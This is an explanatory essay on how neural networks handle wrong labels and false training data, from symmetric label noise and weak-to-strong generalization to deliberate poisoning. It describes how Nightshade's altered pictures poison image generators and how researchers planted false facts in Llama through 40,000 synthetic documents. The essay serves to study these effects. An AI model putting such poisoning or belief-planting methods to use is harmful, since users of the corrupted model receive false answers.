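Suppose a network learns to sort pictures into ten kinds of animal, and its training data include 1,000 pictures of cats. Someone mislabels 400 of them and spreads the errors evenly over the other nine labels, so 600 are still labeled "cat" and about 44 have each wrong label. The network's training error is lowest if it gives "cat" a probability of about 0.6 and each other label about 0.04, so its best guess for a new cat is still "cat". If 600 of the cat pictures are labeled "dog" instead, its best guess will be "dog".

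| Errors among 1,000 cat pictures | Labelled "cat" | Most common wrong label | The network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, spread evenly | 600 | about 44 | "cat" |
| 850, spread evenly | 150 | about 94 | "cat" |
| 400, all "dog" | 600 | 400 | "cat" |
| 600, all "dog" | 400 | 600 | "dog" |
| 1,000, all "dog" | 0 | 1,000 | "dog" |

If α is the share of wrong labels and K is the number of labels, "cat" stays ahead of evenly spread errors as long as

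1 − α > α/(K − 1), which is the same as α < (K − 1)/K

If there are ten labels and the errors are spread evenly among the nine wrong ones, "cat" remains the most common label for pictures of cats as long as fewer than 90% of their labels are wrong. If all the errors go to one wrong label, the limit is 50%, because "cat" is the most common label only if 1 − α > α, where α is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

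Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that evenly spread errors below the limit do no lasting harm. The proof assumes unlimited training data and a network whose predicted probabilities approach the true shares of the labels. It also covers ambiguous pictures. If p is the probability that a picture shows a cat, the probability that it carries the label "cat" is

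q = α/(K − 1) + (1 − α − α/(K − 1))·p

Suppose there are ten possible labels, and 40% of pictures are given a wrong one, chosen evenly from the other nine. If a picture has probability p of showing a given object, it will carry that object's label with a probability of about 0.044 + 0.556p. A blurry picture that is 70% likely to show a cat and 30% likely to show a dog will therefore be labeled "cat" 43% of the time and "dog" 21% of the time. The errors narrow the gap, but "cat" is still the more likely label.

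In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with 100 random labels added for every correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so the correct label was only slightly more common than each wrong one, by about 11 to 10. The network still recognised more than 90% of new digits. Noisier labels required more data. With 10 random labels for each correct one, 2,000 correct labels were enough to reach 90%, but with 50 random labels it took 10,000. Networks also performed well when some wrong labels were more common than others, provided the correct label was still slightly more common than any of them.

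Real labelling errors often depend on what is in the picture, which makes them harder for a network to overcome. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 cats are hairless and people have labelled 25 of those as dogs. Only 2.5% of the labels are wrong, but most of the hairless cats are labelled as dogs, so the network will probably learn to classify hairless cats as dogs.

If all 1,000 cats are labeled "dog", the pictures and labels contain no contradiction. Even if the data also include real dogs with the right label, "dog" will just cover two kinds of animal that look rather different, as it already covers chihuahuas and wolfhounds. Only other evidence can reveal a conflict, such as text describing how dogs bark, combined with a video in which one of these "dogs" meows. A network trained only on pictures and ten labels has no such evidence, so it is in the same position as the toddler whose whole family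 has swapped the words.

In all these cases, the network gives the most common label for pictures of that kind. It would have given the wrong label if the errors had been in the majority, so its correct answers are not evidence that it rejects errors.

### Do networks resist wrong labels during training?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with a random one. Several networks still learned to give the assigned label for every training picture, and training took only slightly longer than usual. On new pictures they were right about 10% of the time, which is chance. Another network learned 95% of the random labels for more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

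Ordinary training therefore doesn't stop a network from learning a wrong label. Researchers still discuss what this means for theories of learning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), for example, examines why networks that can fit random labels do well on new pictures when trained on correct labels.

The order in which networks learn may be part of the answer. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on data in which 20% to 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on correctly labelled new pictures peaked before the networks had learned all their training labels, and then fell. The networks first learned patterns that many pictures shared and memorised the exceptions later, much as the small diffusion models made good faces before they began to copy.

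Partway through training, a network may answer "cat" for a picture of a cat labeled "dog". The training program counts this answer as an error and adjusts the network's settings until it answers "dog".

Software can use the same disagreement to find wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets in this way:

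1. A network predicted the label of each example without having trained on that example, so it couldn't have memorised the answer.
2. The software used the predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong. It allowed for some mix-ups being more common than others, since people are more likely to label a tiger "cheetah" than "CD player".
3. For each example, it subtracted the probability of the likeliest other label from the probability of the given label.
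4. It flagged the examples with the lowest results, and people checked them.

If the network gives a picture labelled "dog" a probability of 0.05 for "dog" and 0.90 for "cat", the difference is −0.85, and the picture will be near the top of the list of suspected errors. The researchers had five people look at each flagged example they checked, and counted it as an error if fewer than three agreed with the original label. On average, 51% of these examples were errors. The false alarms included a photograph of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit. The researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten test sets were wrong, including about 6% in a standard set from ImageNet.

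The network notices wrong labels only in a limited sense. It makes a prediction, the software compares that prediction with the label, and people decide whether the label is wrong. The method also misses any error consistent enough for the network to learn. Large networks may be more prone to learning such errors. On the mislabelled examples, they reproduced the original wrong labels more often than small networks did, and they were less accurate when scored against the corrected labels.

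### Can a model outdo a faulty teacher?

The networks discussed so far had little to learn from except the labels. A large language model learns from a great deal of text before anyone gives it labels for a particular task, so a wrong label may conflict with what it has already learned.

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens then. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples and used its partly wrong labels to train a much stronger model. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the stronger model had achieved:

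gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a teacher about as capable as GPT-2. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

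The students also copied some mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so some of the shared answers must have been wrong. Larger students copied fewer errors, the opposite of what Northcutt and colleagues found for image networks. The difference may be because the language models had learned about the tasks from other sources, while the image networks had learned from data with similar labelling mistakes. Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. For the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

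Later theory helps to explain which of a teacher's errors a student learns. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a simplified student and show that it inherits the teacher errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest errors follow a pattern the student can learn. A teacher that mislabels cats at random may therefore do less harm than one that always mislabels hairless cats. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most explanations give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity or training that stops before the student absorbs the teacher's errors.

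A student model can also learn which teacher to rely on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method in which a strong model learns from several weak ones and adjusts how much weight each gets. It typically gave the most weight to the best teacher without being given information about which one that was. This resembles how the toddlers learned less from a speaker who misnamed things. But the method began with examples on which all the teachers agreed, so it would have missed a mistake they shared.

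*Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to predict which of a teacher's labels to trust, reports that students of weak teachers still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a much better result from a team of nine AI agents that searched for new training methods. On questions about which chat response is better, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap between the weak teacher and a model trained on correct labels, compared with 23% for the best method two researchers had tuned by hand.

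One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, looked for a pattern in the student's internal activity that separated right answers from wrong ones, without using correct labels. It then gave little weight to examples where this pattern contradicted the teacher's label. This comes close to a model rejecting labels that conflict with what it already knows, although the training method, rather than the model, discounted them. The student had only 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

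### Deliberate mislabelling

The limits of 90% and 50% apply to errors that were not chosen to do as much damage as possible. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them without permission learn the wrong thing. The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023) gives the example of a generator that responds to "photo of a dog" with a picture of a cat.

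About 300 altered pictures were enough to confuse Stable Diffusion in this way, according to PC Gamer's *New anti-AI tool 'poisons' generative models to protect artwork from unauthorized robo-Rembrandts*. The damage can also spread to related concepts. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a way to encourage companies to license the pictures they train on.

The generator did not detect or reject the false examples. A person who had seen thousands of dogs probably wouldn't start drawing cats instead of dogs because of a few hundred odd pictures. However, the generators in these tests date from 2023, and companies may now filter their training data more carefully.

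### What happens when the training text is false?

A wrong label is a kind of false statement, and researchers have tested how readily language models accept other false statements. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). For each fact, an AI model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

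Llama adopted most of the facts. After the cake documents, for example, it used 450°F when writing code for a smart oven. When the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, belief in the planted facts fell only slightly. The models also kept most of the facts after a debate with another AI model that pointed out contradictions.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either. When another model, Qwen3-32B, was tested, it mentioned in its reasoning for one answer that 350°F is common advice, compared that with the false claim of 450°F, and chose 450°F anyway.

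False facts were less firmly established in the model when they contradicted basic knowledge. One was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The researchers also looked for signs of doubt inside the models. Ordinary probes for truth mostly classified the planted claims as true. Probes trained to separate planted falsehoods from true facts detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim. For instance, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected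 that difference.

Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on contradictory texts tended to adopt the more frequent claim, and other work in which models favoured sources that looked trustworthy. Correct examples can also teach a model when to make a mistake. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned a typical student's mistake and then applied it to problems where it didn't belong. When at least a quarter of the examples were correct, the models still made the mistake, but only on the intended type of problem, and nothing in the training identified it as a mistake.

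*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models can also favour the more credible source when two claims in a prompt conflict, even when they could decline to choose. The models' stated preferences often differed from their choices, so asking a model which sources it favours is a poor way to find out.

### Does a model notice a false statement nobody asks about?

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide the most direct evidence. They put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and used a method that translates the activity in the model's middle layers into words. Nobody had asked the model whether the facts were true, but words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" came up more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none.

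The model's answers included little about questioning a wrong label. When they followed a false claim, they nearly always included a note that the claim came from the prompt. Such a note is a kind of caution, but it doesn't identify the claim as false.

The researchers then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the fact. This taught the model to accept new false facts in the same position. On simple questions, the model presented the false fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000. The internal signs that a fact was false faded to about the level for true facts.

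A model can register a statement as false without being asked, but training can remove this signal. How much it removes depends on the training. Models that had learned a single planted fact still registered other false facts as false. The method only counts certain words, so it could miss some of a model's doubts.

### When the picture and the words disagree

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a paper sign with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. CLIP was trained on data from the web, where a visible product name is usually a good clue to what a picture shows. In this test CLIP could only choose the best match from a list of labels, so it had no way to report that the picture showed an apple with a sign on it.

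Vision-language models can answer in sentences, but they too have tended to favour words over pictures. *Words or Vision* (2025) describes tests in which models received a picture and text that contradicted it. Most of the models favoured the text more than half the time, especially those with openly available weights. One of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, relied on the text more often when the text was wrong than when it was right. Claude Sonnet was the hardest to mislead. These models are well over a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

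Following the text over the picture can be reasonable. If a dog is hard to make out and the caption names its breed, the caption is probably the better evidence, much as two-year-olds are often right to believe an adult about an unusual animal. Following the text is clearly a failure only when the picture is plain enough to settle the question.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested plainer cases, such as a puma with five legs. Five models judged whether each picture showed an animal with four legs. They were always right about normal animals but averaged only 25% accuracy on altered ones. In a related counting test, removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. The models could therefore detect some of the changes, but a familiar background made the usual answer more likely.

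Newer models still have this problem. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, scored below 50% on the same set of tests, which includes the shoe with four stripes.

A "yes" to the question about four legs doesn't show whether a model failed to detect the fifth leg or detected it and gave the usual answer anyway.

### Would a model speak up without being asked?

The gravity example suggests that a model may not question a wrong label. The model criticised the false law when asked to look for errors but used it when asked to solve a problem. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured a similar effect in a model that had to finish another model's faulty solutions. As it received more of each faulty solution, its share of correct answers fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that repeated the other model's wrong result rose from 1% to 35%.

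The researchers also asked the finishing model to point out errors in the same partial solutions, without showing it the right answer. The errors it flagged were about as likely to be real in long passages as in short ones. The model could therefore recognise mistakes that it might otherwise have carried forward. But the test didn't measure how many errors the model missed, so it may not have noticed some that misled it.

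One plausible reason for the difference is that text usually continues in line with what came before. After half a solution, the most likely next step builds on it, while a request to find errors makes criticism likely. A model that flags a wrong label on request may therefore flag some correct ones too. Its success with wrong labels is hard to interpret without a test on correct labels too.

People often behave similarly. An employee asked to finish a colleague's report may not check the figures on the first page. But if the employee later finds a mistake in them, they can remember it the next time, which raises the question of whether a model can do the same.

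### Can a model revise what it has learned?

If someone corrects a model by telling it that the animal in a picture is a cat, the model can use the right name for the rest of the conversation. The correction doesn't change the model's settings, however, so the next conversation will start with the old error unless the correction is stored and supplied again.

Learning that a source was unreliable doesn't seem to help much either. Some preschoolers revise a new word when its source proves inaccurate, but Llama kept most of the planted facts when told that it had just learned something false. The comparison is rough because the children knew which word had come from the unreliable speaker, but Llama wasn't told which fact was false.

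More training can change what a model has learned, as it did with the planted facts. But people chose the documents that replaced 350°F with 450°F, and would have to do the same to correct the error. Someone also has to find bad examples before removing them from the training data, which is difficult with Nightshade's pictures. PC Gamer reports that they may need to be identified one by one.
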